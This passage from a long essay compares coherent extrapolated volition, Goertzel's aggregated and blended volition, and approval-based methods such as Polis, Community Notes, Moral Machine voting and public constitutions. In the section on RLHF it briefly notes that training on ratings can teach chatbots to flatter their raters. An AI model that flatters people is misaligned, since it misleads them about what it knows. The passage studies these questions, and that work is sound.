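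Yudkowsky accepted much of this for dealings between humans. He wrote that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering. If the friend, Fred, says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. But Yudkowsky thought a very powerful AI needed different precautions. Suppose someone gives Fred a genie that warns him when a wish is dangerous but grants it anyway if he insists. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between killing Fred with that genie and killing him with a bullet.

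CEV's shutdown safeguard also covers resentment, provided that people would still feel it after reflection. An AI following CEV would not necessarily interfere with Fred's marriage, since Yudkowsky expected it to choose a few background rules for everyone and leave the details of individual lives alone. But he thought only that humanity would probably choose this restriction, and did not build it into the starting procedure.

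CAV counts the resentment that Fred feels now but would give up on reflection, while CEV does not. In practice, an AI could often avoid this conflict. Yudkowsky lists several things a helper could do when Fred asks for the box without the diamond: advise him to take the other box, open both and let him look, hand him the right one, move the diamond into the box he chose, or let him learn from his mistake. Opening the boxes gives Fred the facts and leaves the decision to him. An AI could likewise tell Fred why he is attracted to Susie and let him marry her anyway.

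Goertzel's second argument was that an inconsistent person has many possible future selves. Which one Fred becomes depends on what happens to him and on the sometimes chaotic workings of his mind. An AI could define the extrapolated Fred as an average of these people, but it would have to choose a type of average, and different types may give different answers. Present-day Fred might not regard any of these people as himself. Yudkowsky had raised the same problem, writing that different futures of the same Fred would design different AIs and asking whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. He hoped that people's wish to be better would sometimes reduce the uncertainty. For example, someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might, as a nicer person, predictably move to Australia. But he admitted that the same wish can increase the uncertainty when people don't know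 what kind of person they want to become.

Goertzel's third argument was that growing past illusions and inconsistencies is part of being human, and that CEV tries to skip this process and deliver a world based on its expected result. Part of being Fred is realising for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. If an AI works this out for him and shapes his world accordingly, it takes something from him even if it is correct. Goertzel also suspected that a mind with all its inconsistencies resolved might no longer seem human. CAV would instead summarise people as they are, and the summary would change with them.

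This is a good reason to let Fred make his own mistake about Susie, but not to let him find out that he was wrong about Steve by killing him. The value of learning from mistakes depends on who they harm, and a powerful AI that acts on the mistaken wishes of billions of people could do great harm.

Yudkowsky wanted people to grow up too. He described CEV as including a gradual switch to direct voting, in which people's votes could determine what the AI does once they know enough and are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. He and Goertzel differ most over the period before that, when people's decisions are still unreliable and the AI is already powerful.

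### The bad side of present wishes

Goertzel admitted that CAV would probably inherit more of the "bad" aspects of humanity than CEV, but said it felt "more human" to him. This is a more serious weakness than his remark suggests, because averaging removes bad wishes only when they are unusual.

*Position*, the 2026 paper that favours people's aspirations over their revealed preferences, cites a UNICEF finding that roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. That belief would fail a simple worldwide majority test, though it would pass in countries where most people hold it. The paper also counts well over two billion adults in countries where surveys find that majorities reject same-sex relationships. This total includes people who disagree with the majority, so it overstates how many hold the view. Even so, it shows that a population-wide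 summary could contain goals that would horrify many of the people who want AI to respect human values.

The paper's evidence on corruption raises a harder problem. In one survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe in the course of one's duties was "never justifiable". Those who didn't say "never" don't necessarily approve of bribery, and the paper attributes such attitudes to living under bad institutions. Where jobs go to people with connections, a parent who wants work for their child has reason to seek them. An AI that helped every parent do this would strengthen the system that most of them would like to escape.

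CAV's evidence criterion can't correct this wish, because the parent is right that connections get people jobs. But the wish depends on circumstances that a powerful AI could change. CEV would at least take into account what the parent would want under fairer institutions, though somebody would have to decide which institutions to imagine.

Present wishes may also be the product of manipulation. Ed Porter, commenting on Goertzel's post, argued that powerful interest groups influence both the media and government, so CAV was unlikely to draw on the views of an unmanipulated public. He wanted to make society more collectively intelligent first. Goertzel doubted that education or better web technology could achieve much, because he thought the obstacles lay in human motivation and emotion. He thought a powerful AI running CAV could produce something valuable from people as they were.

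His own fix, counting only what people want and believe when they are reflective, would do little about Fred, who has a settled hatred and a respectable-sounding story to justify it. Even when calm, Fred would explain that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Long-standing prejudices usually come with such stories, which people can repeat calmly.

The evidence criterion is a stronger repair, but it weakens Goertzel's case against extrapolation. Fred says he wants box A because he believes it contains the diamond. If CAV replaces that belief with the well-supported one that the diamond is in box B, and keeps Fred's goal of having the diamond, the AI should give him box B. CEV would recommend the same on these facts. CAV then departs from Fred's stated choice, so it can no longer be defended as taking people's choices as they are. It still stops short of CEV because it doesn't account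 for how the new belief would change Fred's other goals.

An interviewer can ask people directly, "What would you prefer if this belief turned out to be false?" *Position* calls this an improvement on collecting immediate reactions, but only a partial one, because the answer may still reflect what the person already believes. Someone certain that box A holds the diamond, for example, may not take the question seriously. Yudkowsky considered an extreme case in which Fred refuses to discuss the possibility that he is wrong, then is indignant when the box turns out to be empty. He said that Fred's volition on the matter was muddled.

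### Whether reflection leads to one place

All of this assumes there is a fact about what people would want on reflection. A commenter named Marcello questioned this in a 2008 discussion of Yudkowsky's writing on metaethics, suggesting that the arguments a person comes to trust may depend on the order in which they hear them, and even on their mood. If so, an AI could extrapolate the same person to very different conclusions without making a mistake.

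Suppose Fred will hear ten arguments about a moral question and accept each one only if it fits with those he has already accepted. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders in which he could hear them. An AI could simulate a large sample of these orders and count the results. If Fred ends up opposed to slavery in 99% of them, the order hardly matters. If he ends up opposed to eating meat in 55% and in favour of it in 45%, there is no single answer to what he would want if he knew more, and the slight majority would be a poor basis for deciding what he eats.

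Yudkowsky's answer was his rule that an AI should act only where wishes cohere and leave options open elsewhere. The AI would act on Fred's view of slavery and leave his diet alone. This answers the objection in principle, but how much the AI could do would depend on how many questions resemble slavery rather than diet. Sceptics of CEV suspect that very few important questions have a stable answer.

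Others have replied that a person who knew more would also know about order effects. Fred would presumably dislike having his morals depend on which argument he heard first, so he would go back over the arguments until he reached a view that didn't. This could work, and it is roughly what careful people try to do. But the second round of thinking might be no less sensitive to order than the first. Two versions of Fred might each conclude, after checking carefully, that the other was misled by what he heard early on.

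A bolder reply is that a single answer isn't necessary. If reflection could end at several places, all much better than the present, then any of them would be a good outcome. Yudkowsky said in 2004 that having several endpoints, each the best by its own standard, was fine so long as people ended up in a nice place to live. This seems right about the stakes, since nobody should prefer a catastrophe to a good future merely because another future might have been equally good. But it weakens CEV's claim to carry out humanity's wishes. Those who would have preferred another endpoint can reasonably ask why they didn't get it, and telling them that the chosen one is also good doesn't show that it is what they wanted.

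Goertzel and Pitt saw no strong reason to expect human wishes to converge. They observed that people of similar intelligence can differ greatly in their ethics because they build their beliefs from experiences in different orders, perhaps starting from different childhood assumptions. This argument extends Marcello's objection to whole lives. They added that even if extrapolated wishes converged, the result might not reflect human desires or needs in any way humans could understand.

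Nobody has carried out an extrapolation that either side could cite. Surveys that inform people and then question them again cover only the earliest part of the process, and agreement after a weekend of discussion is weak evidence about agreement after a thousand years.

People could not easily check the result either. Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led to this. He was sure that something about a good future would horrify people today as well. He considered having a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the extrapolated outcome and answer yes or no. Such a judge could block moral progress by vetoing whatever is shocking, but without one, nobody might notice that the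 extrapolation had gone wrong. Yudkowsky left open whether the theory would require a judge.

### Ideal advisers

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem for individuals well before CEV. Peter Railton proposed in the 1980s that what is good for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person, with full information and error-free reasoning, would want the actual person to want. This may differ from what the idealised person would want for themselves. For example, a Fred who knew everything would not want to read detective novels, because he would already know how they end, but he might still want the ordinary Fred to read them.

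The distinction between choosing for oneself and advising one's present self partly answers Goertzel's argument about growth. An adviser who cared about Fred could see that he would gain from discovering his own mistakes, and recommend letting him do so. Yudkowsky's short definition of CEV, "our wish if we knew more", doesn't specify whether the extrapolated people are choosing for themselves or advising their present selves. On the first reading, an AI that gave Fred the life his idealised self would enjoy might make him miserable.

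David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised objections to theories of this kind in the 1990s. Sobel doubted that one adviser could know what every possible life is like for the person living it. To compare a quiet life in a convent fairly with a loud one on tour with a band, the adviser needs to know how each feels to live. But someone who remembers the tour may be unable to experience the convent as a nun who has known nothing else does. If the adviser tries the lives one after another, each affects how the next one feels, so the order matters again. If the adviser forgets each life before trying the next, they still have to remember all of them together to compare them.

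Rosati asked why the adviser's opinion should carry authority for the actual person. Someone who had absorbed all that information might be so different from Fred that Fred could fairly regard them as a stranger. The adviser also needs some character traits, since a timid person and a bold one may draw different lessons from the same information. Whoever specifies the adviser has to choose which of Fred's traits to keep, and that choice may determine the advice. Goertzel makes the same point briefly when he worries that Fred might not see his future selves as himself.

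These objections are strongest against the demand for *full* information. Learning which box contains the diamond helps Fred without turning him into a stranger or requiring him to live a thousand lives. The case for correcting wishes is therefore strong where the correction is small and the person would soon agree with it. It gets weaker as the idealised person becomes harder to recognise, which is why Yudkowsky already worried about distance. An AI could take the first few steps of an extrapolation without assuming that it has a definite endpoint.

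### Blending views through discussion

With coherent blended volition, Goertzel tried to get some of the benefits of reflection without having a machine do the reflecting. He and Pitt chose the new name to stop readers from mistaking CAV for an average, which is a natural mistake because one of its four criteria is average similarity to the population's views.

Goertzel and Pitt took the idea of a conceptual blend from Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner's work on creativity. A blend combines key parts of existing ideas into something compact that resembles each of them but is also a new whole. Suppose half of a family wants a holiday in the mountains and the other half wants the sea. The average is a point midway between the two, which may have neither mountains nor sea. A blend might be a week of walking on sea cliffs, which nobody had suggested but which has enough height and water to satisfy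 everyone.

Goertzel and Pitt say that the people who will have to live with a blend of views must agree that it captures enough of the essence of their own. CAV has no such test, so its result can be close to people's views by some measure of distance even if many of them would reject it when they saw it.

Goertzel and Pitt's model for producing blends is a method described by Adam Kahane and Peter Senge, in which people on opposite sides of a conflict explore possible futures together in great detail. The participants develop personal ties, and discussing concrete situations helps them get past abstract slogans. They may also arrive at ideas that nobody with only one point of view would have had. Goertzel and Pitt say that this method helped to end apartheid in South Africa peacefully. The example is impressive, but it is a single case and many other forces were at work, so it can't show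 how much the discussions contributed or whether they would succeed among billions of people.

Goertzel and Pitt expected such discussions to involve many of the same kinds of extrapolation as CEV. People in a good discussion learn facts, hear new arguments and influence one another, so on a small scale they come to know more and grow up farther together. But they do the extrapolating themselves, with software to help them communicate. Goertzel and Pitt preferred this partly because they thought humans should define collective human values. They also thought that building tools for deep discussion, though hard, would be much easier than building an AI that could extrapolate humanity's wishes.

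CBV addresses all three of Goertzel's complaints about CEV, at least in outline. People have less reason to resent conclusions they reached themselves. Nobody has to choose among Fred's possible future selves, because only the actual Fred takes part in the discussion. Fred also does his own growing, at his own pace. But CBV gives up much of what made CAV attractive. No formula defines a good blend, so nobody could compute one from a database of opinions or test it with simple simulated agents.

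The proposal also relies on web technology making people much wiser together, which Goertzel had told Porter two years earlier it would not do. Goertzel and Pitt did recognise that the internet of 2012 was badly suited to the task. It let people gather with others who shared their interests, it encouraged very short messages, and its search engines and recommendation systems showed people what they already found comfortable. They wanted long exchanges between people who would not normally meet, with moderators to keep the discussion civil. They also suggested that an advanced AI could moderate, summarise the participants' views and identify conflicts for the next round.

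The more the AI does, however, the less clear it is that people are in charge. Goertzel and Pitt imagined an AI that makes routine political decisions from profiles of what each person believes, and asks people to take part directly when an issue is contentious. Such an AI would already be predicting what people want, and might also be deciding which issues are contentious enough to ask them about. A moderator who chooses which argument people hear first can also influence what they conclude, for the reason Marcello gave.

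The greatest difficulty with CBV is how much agreement it requires. LessWrong's entry on CBV describes the goal as a solution "with which no human would disagree", and says that every person whose views go into the blend must accept it. Goertzel and Pitt ask in one place that the parties agree "to some extent", and in another that everybody agree. If unanimity is required, one person among billions can block the result, and those who most want to harm others can demand concessions in return for their consent. The bargaining scheme that Yudkowsky abandoned had a similar flaw. If less than unanimity is enough, someone has to decide how many objectors to overrule, so CBV still needs an aggregation rule.

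The test also doesn't distinguish which views deserve a place in the blend. Fred may truthfully say that any settlement without some harm to Steve leaves out the essence of Fred's position. *Position* makes this objection to a related proposal, in which the people whom an AI affects negotiate the standards it should follow. If they bring harmful values to the negotiation, those values may end up in the standards. A group can reach a friendly, sincere agreement that harms someone who had no part in it.

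### Agreement with an AI in the middle

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, drafts statements that people with different opinions might endorse as a group. It resembles the facilitator Goertzel and Pitt had imagined, in that software proposes the wording and people judge whether it represents them. But accepting a statement on one political question is a much smaller matter than accepting a set of goals for a powerful AI. People can endorse the same statement for different reasons, and they may disagree again once they have to apply it to a new case.

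Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, object to the assumption that a society has some deep shared objective, which everyone's better self would endorse, and that disagreement ultimately comes from misunderstanding. They cite Tessler's work and CEV as examples of this view. They think that societies work despite disagreements that no amount of argument will remove, because people share ways of handling conflict even though they don't share objectives. Trying to align everyone may do harm, because it may amount to one group imposing its values on others.

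The criticism applies best to CEV's hope that people's wishes will converge. It is less fair to CBV, which allows people to keep different views so long as each can find enough of their own in the result. CEV's defenders could also reply that leaving options open where wishes conflict is a way of living with disagreement. But Leibo and colleagues identify a point that all these proposals tend to neglect, which is that people can settle a dispute fairly without coming to agree. A family that can't agree on a holiday can take turns, and the following year each side will still prefer its own choice. An AI might need fair procedures of this kind more than a single summary of what everybody wants.

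### Aspirations with a fixed floor

*Position* proposes deciding some things before consulting anyone's wishes. It criticises CEV as "volitional all the way down" and proposes a floor that would hold whatever anybody wanted. Within that floor, the AI's objective is competence, which means solving the problem the user actually has, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may do so.

The paper argues that half of this floor is already part of CEV, because an AI can't work out what people would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster" without accurate beliefs and competent reasoning. People can check these qualities now, for example by comparing an AI's forecasts with what happens, but they can't yet check the final result of an extrapolation. Honesty is a separate commitment, because an AI that cares only about results might learn that exaggerating the benefits of a medicine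 makes patients more likely to take it. The paper treats honesty as a fixed limit so that the AI can't trade it for a better outcome.

The floor leads to sensible results in Fred's case. The AI would not help him kill Steve, because that would be unlawful, however popular the killing might be and whatever an idealised Fred would say. The marriage would not violate the floor, so the AI would leave that decision to him. If he asked for its opinion, it could be honest about his mother.

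One objection is that accuracy, honesty and the rule of law are the values of a particular culture, which the paper traces to the Western Enlightenment. The paper replies that each can be judged by a standard other than popular opinion. Accuracy, for instance, is judged against the facts, and honesty against what the speaker believes. This differs from asking how many people tolerate bribery, but it doesn't show that these values should take priority when they conflict with something else people care about, such as loyalty or kindness. The paper also concedes that choosing them belongs to a tradition. The rule of law is the hardest of these values to defend, because the paper defines it as rules applying predictably and to everyone, and a cruel rule can meet both conditions.

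The floor also leaves most questions open, by design. The paper describes choices such as growth against conservation, or individual freedom against duty to family, as legitimate trade-offs on which an AI should adapt to different populations. For those choices, the AI still needs to know what people want, and someone still has to decide whether to take their answers as given, correct them, or ask people to discuss the choices first.

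## How public approval data could stand in for aggregated volition

Approval data contain much less information than the gobses that CAV requires, because a vote for a statement gives one fact about one person on one day. The proposal is to collect enough of these facts to estimate which goals are close to the ones people hold.

### Why approval is an attractive substitute

People can supply approval data now, without brain scanners. A vote leaves less to an analyst's interpretation than a scan would, because the person has answered the question directly. Votes are also cheap to collect. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues collected 38,252 votes from about a thousand Americans on how a chatbot should behave. Organisers can repeat such a poll every year, so the results can change as people do, which Goertzel wanted from CAV.

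The simplest version of CAV also supports a mathematical argument for polling. With the ordinary average, an unconnected item's effect on similarity depends only on the share of people who accept it. A poll measures that share directly, so nobody has to work out the rest of anyone's gobs. The argument fails for other kinds of average. If the distances are squared, the result also depends on how often the same person disagrees with the outcome, so the calculation requires each person's full set of answers as well as the totals.

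There is also a political argument for polling, which gives every participant an equal vote. The usual alternative is for a company's staff to decide. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a few people currently make many of the important choices in AI development, though the results affect almost everyone.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, warns against assuming that society has a single aggregate view that a good enough survey would uncover. Designers must decide whose views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them, and different decisions can produce different ethics. CAV has the same problem, since its free parameters also change the result. Approval data make the problem easier to see, because someone must choose the voters and the questions before a poll can begin.

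### Early proposals

Besides questionnaires and reactions to scenarios, Goertzel and Pitt suggested gathering a consensus about human values from systems such as Wikipedia and social media, then using it as input for an AI's highest goals. One of their models was a 2007 experiment in which the New Zealand police invited the public to help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki before a draft went to parliament. Unlike poll respondents, wiki contributors have to deal with one another's wording, and they produce a shared text instead of a count.

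Goertzel and Pitt also suggested sentiment analysis, in which software estimates from people's posts how they feel about an event. It is quick and reaches people who would never fill in a questionnaire. They acknowledged suspicions that it may not reflect what a population really feels, but expected it to improve along with AI. They had stronger doubts about short online exchanges, such as the comments under rock videos on YouTube, where many people assert that jazz or classical music is better. Software could count these comments as disapproval of rock, but it could not determine whether the commenters wanted anything done about it.

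Goertzel and Pitt also proposed using approval on a small scale to teach an AI ethics. OpenCog could start with a bias toward seeking a human teacher's approval, and players of online games could give feedback on how ethically its characters behave. They considered giving more weight to feedback from socially accepted players, measured perhaps by how often other people come back to talk to them. This might filter out vandals, but it would also give popular players more influence over the AI's morals than shy ones.

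In 2015, a participant in an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made a bolder suggestion. The group was discussing Paul Christiano's idea of an AI that acts as one human overseer would approve. The participant worried that a superintelligence controlled by one person or one military power could be as dangerous as an uncontrolled one, and proposed that it seek the approval of humanity instead. Mobile phones would make this possible, since half of Africa's population was forecast to own one by 2017. The participant also wanted people to vote behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, seeing what a decision would do but not whether they themselves would gain or lose. The reply was that many people would not understand the questions.

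The veil of ignorance would be hard to arrange. Rawls could stipulate that his imaginary people don't know who they are, but a real farmer who reads about a change in water prices knows that she is a farmer. The organisers would have to describe each decision without revealing who benefits, which might leave out much of what voters need to judge it.

Among those who proposed or tried these methods, only Goertzel and Pitt present them as a way to realise CAV. The people behind the later projects described below do not, and when they discuss an ideal of this kind, it is usually Yudkowsky's. Treating these projects as approximations of CAV is therefore an interpretation. It is a natural one because the projects collect people's present judgments and combine them without idealising them first.

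### From votes to a decision

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, describe a table called a will matrix. It has a row for every person and a column for every item that people might judge, such as a wish, a moral principle or a plan for a city. Each cell records how well the item fits what the person wants. Using approval data to guide an AI involves choosing the columns, filling the cells and combining the rows.

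The columns could contain statements, actions or outcomes. A statement such as "an AI should tell the truth" is easy to put to millions of people and covers many cases, but people who agree with it may disagree about what to tell a dying patient. Ratings of particular actions, such as a chatbot's answers, avoid this vagueness, but somebody has to infer a general rule from them. Outcomes are closest to what people care about, but an AI can only use ratings of them if it can predict which outcome each action will produce.

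Konya and colleagues suggest scoring a possible future for a person by multiplying their support for each statement by the degree to which the future fits it, then adding up the results. Suppose a resident's support is 1 for quiet streets and 0.5 for cheap transport, and a new bus plan fits quiet streets to degree 0.2 and cheap transport to degree 0.8. The plan scores 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 for that resident. A poll can measure support, but the degrees of fit are forecasts, and people's approval of a forecast doesn't make it accurate.

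Only some clicks are suitable for filling a cell. Konya and colleagues argue that an action reveals what someone wants only if it is deliberate and the person understands what it will affect. Voting in an election meets this condition, but liking a post on social media usually does not, because few people mean it as an instruction to an AI.

Most of the cells will stay empty because no one has time to judge every item. Konya and colleagues imagine that every person on Earth contributes one item and can judge any item in 10 seconds. Someone who judged items nonstop for a year would get through about 3.2 million of the roughly 8 billion, or 0.04%. Judging them all would take more than 30 lifetimes.

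Software therefore has to predict the missing votes. One technique, collaborative filtering, finds people whose recorded votes resemble yours and uses their other votes to guess yours, much as a film service recommends films. Another infers your votes from the meaning of the items. If you agree that dogs are man's best friend and that people's friends should not come to harm, you would probably agree that dogs should not come to harm. Language models can extend this to items nobody has written yet.

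So the stand-in needs a kind of extrapolation, even though CAV was meant to avoid it. This kind is much more modest than Yudkowsky's, because it predicts what people would say if asked today rather than what they would want after centuries of reflection. Researchers can therefore check a sample of the predictions by asking people. But predicted votes tend to make people look more alike than they are. If someone has voted with her neighbours on 40 statements but would disagree with them on the next one, she is still predicted to vote as they do. CAV already tends to drop unusual goals, and prediction may remove them before the votes are counted.

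### How approval relates to CAV's criteria

The aim of coherent aggregated volition (CAV) is to find a set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, compact, close to the goals and beliefs of the population, and well supported by evidence. Approval data provide evidence only about closeness, and only on the items in the poll.

| Criterion | What approval data contribute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
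| Similarity | The share of people who accept each item on the list | Estimates for items not on the list, and weights for how much each item matters |
| Consistency | Nothing directly, since people can approve of statements that conflict | An editor or a formal model that resolves conflicts |
| Compactness | Nothing, since a poll has as many results as questions | A limit on length, or a search for more general principles |
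| Evidence | Nothing, since a popular belief can be false | Experiments, records and expert judgment |

Even the contribution to similarity depends on who writes the list. If a poll has 50 questions about a chatbot's manners and one about weapons, a gobs can appear very close to the public's views by matching them on manners, even if it differs on weapons. Polls about AI also tend to ask what it should do and seldom ask what people believe about the world, so they would miss the disagreement between the two parents about vaccines. Asking people for their reasons would reveal it, but reasons are much harder to count than votes.

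The consistency problem arises even with ordinary statements. Huang and colleagues started their poll with some example statements of their own, including one that the AI should protect free speech even when the content may be offensive and another that it should not say racist or sexist things. A reasonable person could approve of both, but the approval totals would not determine what a chatbot should do when a user asks for a racist joke.

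### Two groups and two proposals

The choice of aggregation rule can reverse a result even when everyone votes sincerely. Suppose group A makes up 70% of voters and group B the other 30%, and they vote on two proposals.

| Proposal | Approval in A | Approval in B | Overall approval | Product of the two groups' rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 66% | 0.09 |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

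Overall approval weights each group by its size. For X it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and for Y it is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.60, so X ranks first. A rule that multiplies the groups' approval rates ignores their sizes. It ranks Y first, because a low rate in either group lowers the product.

The right choice depends on what the proposals are. If they are colours for the town hall, pleasing more people seems fine. If X would close the only school in B's neighbourhood, the 10% is a warning sign, and averaging hides it. Approval rates alone can't distinguish these cases, because they don't record how much each voter has at stake.

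CAV's exponent r would not help group B in this vote. If we count only whether each person approves of the winning proposal, every distance is 0 or 1, and raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing. X leaves 34% of people at distance 1 and Y leaves 40%, so X is closer at any exponent. The exponent matters only when we add up distances over many decisions, since members of B may then lose repeatedly and end up far from the result. Multiplying protects them sooner, but somebody has to say who belongs to which group.

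A veil of ignorance does not settle the matter either, because voters who are not acting out of self-interest can still differ in their attitude to risk. A voter who might turn out to be anyone in the town has a 66% chance of becoming someone who approves under X and a 60% chance under Y. A voter who looks only at these overall odds chooses X. A more cautious voter chooses Y, because under X a member of B has only a 10% chance of approving.

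### Polis and Community Notes

Polis, an online platform for public consultation, uses the multiplying rule. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and can add statements for others to vote on. The software then places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together, and divides the map into opinion groups. Huang and colleagues give the formula for a statement's *group-aware consensus*:

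GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s) × …

Each factor is the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees with statement s. The score runs from 0 to 1, and proposal Y's 0.36 is one example. Taiwan's vTaiwan consultation process used Polis to inform ride-sharing policy.

Nobody has to declare a group, because the software finds groups in the votes. This avoids arguments about which social categories matter, but it can miss a minority that votes with everyone else on most statements and differs on one it cares about deeply. The number of groups also affects the ranking. Suppose one proposal has 90% approval in group A and 50% in group B, and a rival has 70% in each. The rival wins by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the software splits A into two halves with the same approval rates, the first proposal wins without any change in the votes, by 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405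 to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343.

Community Notes, on the social network formerly called Twitter, pursues a similar aim by a different calculation. Users write notes about posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the model behind the system. In slightly simplified notation, the rating that user i gives to note j is

rating = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + pᵢ · qⱼ + noise

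Here μ is the general level of ratings, and αᵢ allows for users who are generous or harsh with every note. The term pᵢ · qⱼ is large when the user's ideological position matches the note's slant. βⱼ is the part of a note's rating that shared ideology and the other terms don't explain, and the system selects the note if βⱼ is above a threshold. A simple majority vote would tend to select whatever the largest ideological group liked.

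For the two proposals, if μ and α are zero, every member of A is at +1 and every member of B is at −1, then X's approval rates of 0.9 and 0.1 give β = 0.5 and q = 0.4, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Y's rates give β = 0.6 and q = 0. The model therefore ranks Y first, as Polis does. The real system has to estimate everyone's position from their ratings, but this simple version shows how it can discount the size of the larger camp.

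The two methods can still disagree. Everyone in A and 30% of B approve of a third proposal, Z. Its β is 0.65, the midpoint of the two rates, so the Community Notes model ranks it above Y. Its product is 0.30, so Polis ranks it below Y. People often call both systems "bridging" because they favour ideas that appeal across a divide, but the two need different amounts of support from the far side.

### Voting on what a self-driving car should do

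*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to turn votes into automatic moral decisions. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose between two outcomes, such as killing three passengers or swerving into a pedestrian and his dog. The paper used 18,254,285 of these choices from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each.

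Their method is to collect the comparisons, learn a model of each voter's preferences, combine these into one model of society's preferences, and use that model to decide what a car should do in a new dilemma. The car would use the model only if it had no technical way to avoid the accident and the law did not dictate an answer.

Learning a model of each voter makes up for the missing votes, because nobody could judge every possible crash. In the version that Noothigattu and colleagues built, each outcome a has a typical value μₐ, which depends on features such as the number, age and species of the victims. A person's opinion varies randomly around this value. The chance of preferring outcome a to outcome b is

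P(a over b) = Φ(μₐ − μ_b)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal values give 50%, and an advantage of 0.5 gives about 69%. Once the model has learned how much weight a voter puts on each feature, it can predict that voter's choice in a crash the voter has never seen.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to make the choice of voting rule unimportant. If society's preferences follow this model, the outcome with the highest μ wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. Many familiar rules meet these conditions. This would ease the worry that CAV's free parameters, such as the type of average, could change the winner.

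However, the theorem applies only after the voters have been combined into one model. That model gives each outcome a single typical value with random variation around it, so it can't represent a town where 70% firmly hold one view and 30% firmly hold another. It no longer separates groups A and B, so a rule that multiplies their approval rates can't be applied to it. The voting rules do agree, but combining the voters this way already settles the contested question of how to treat a divided public.

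A related project shows how easy it is to misread approval rates as values. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of kidney patient, and used the answers to choose between sets of matches that would give the same number of people a transplant. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people prefer to save a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, that doesn't mean society values the young patient nine times as much, because nearly everyone might have the same slight preference.

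They defend using votes by arguing that philosophers have not agreed on principles that an engineer could program instead. They also cite Conitzer and colleagues, who suggest that combining many people's moral views may cancel out idiosyncratic mistakes. That is plausible for random mistakes, but not for shared prejudices.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues, as a more basic objection, that researchers who use the Moral Machine's results as a benchmark for ethical decisions treat survey data as a proxy for moral facts. An algorithm can then get a perfect score by copying the public's errors. The objection has less force against CAV, which aims at what people now want rather than at moral facts. For CAV, it matters more whether the votes represent people's wishes, and the data are weak evidence of that. Visitors to the site were self-selected. The site was also originally meant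 to study how people decide, and the idea of using the results to automate decisions came later, so many of the votes probably fail the condition that voters understand what their action will affect.

### Chatbots trained on ratings and public constitutions

Developers already rely heavily on approval to train chatbots, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, such that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). Equal scores give 50%, and an advantage of 1 gives about 73%. Developers then train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO),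 adjusts the chatbot from the comparisons without building a separate reward model. Both methods pool many raters into one system, and Stanford's chapter connects the way DPO does this to a voting rule called the Borda count. Both can also teach a chatbot to flatter its raters.

This training produces no list of goals that the public could read. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, begins with such a list. Developers write principles in plain language, and the model learns to judge its own answers by them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a model's values much more easily when they come from written principles than when they come from the opaque choices of paid raters.

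Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, then let members of the public choose the principles. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. They told participants that the results would become rules for training a chatbot, so these voters, unlike many visitors to the Moral Machine, knew how their votes would be used. Participants voted on a version of Polis, where they had to cast at least 30 votes before they could add a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals that could not be carried out through a constitution.

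About a thousand people cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements, at most about 14% of the roughly 275,000 votes possible. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, with about 65% of them in the larger one. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They then merged similar statements by hand.

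The public therefore determined which statements were popular, and the researchers condensed the result. They acknowledge that many of these decisions were matters of judgment. For example, they could have kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training, or chosen a different cut-off. They matched the length of Anthropic's constitution mainly to make the training more likely to work and the two models easier to compare, and the votes gave no reason to choose 95 ideas over 50 or 200.

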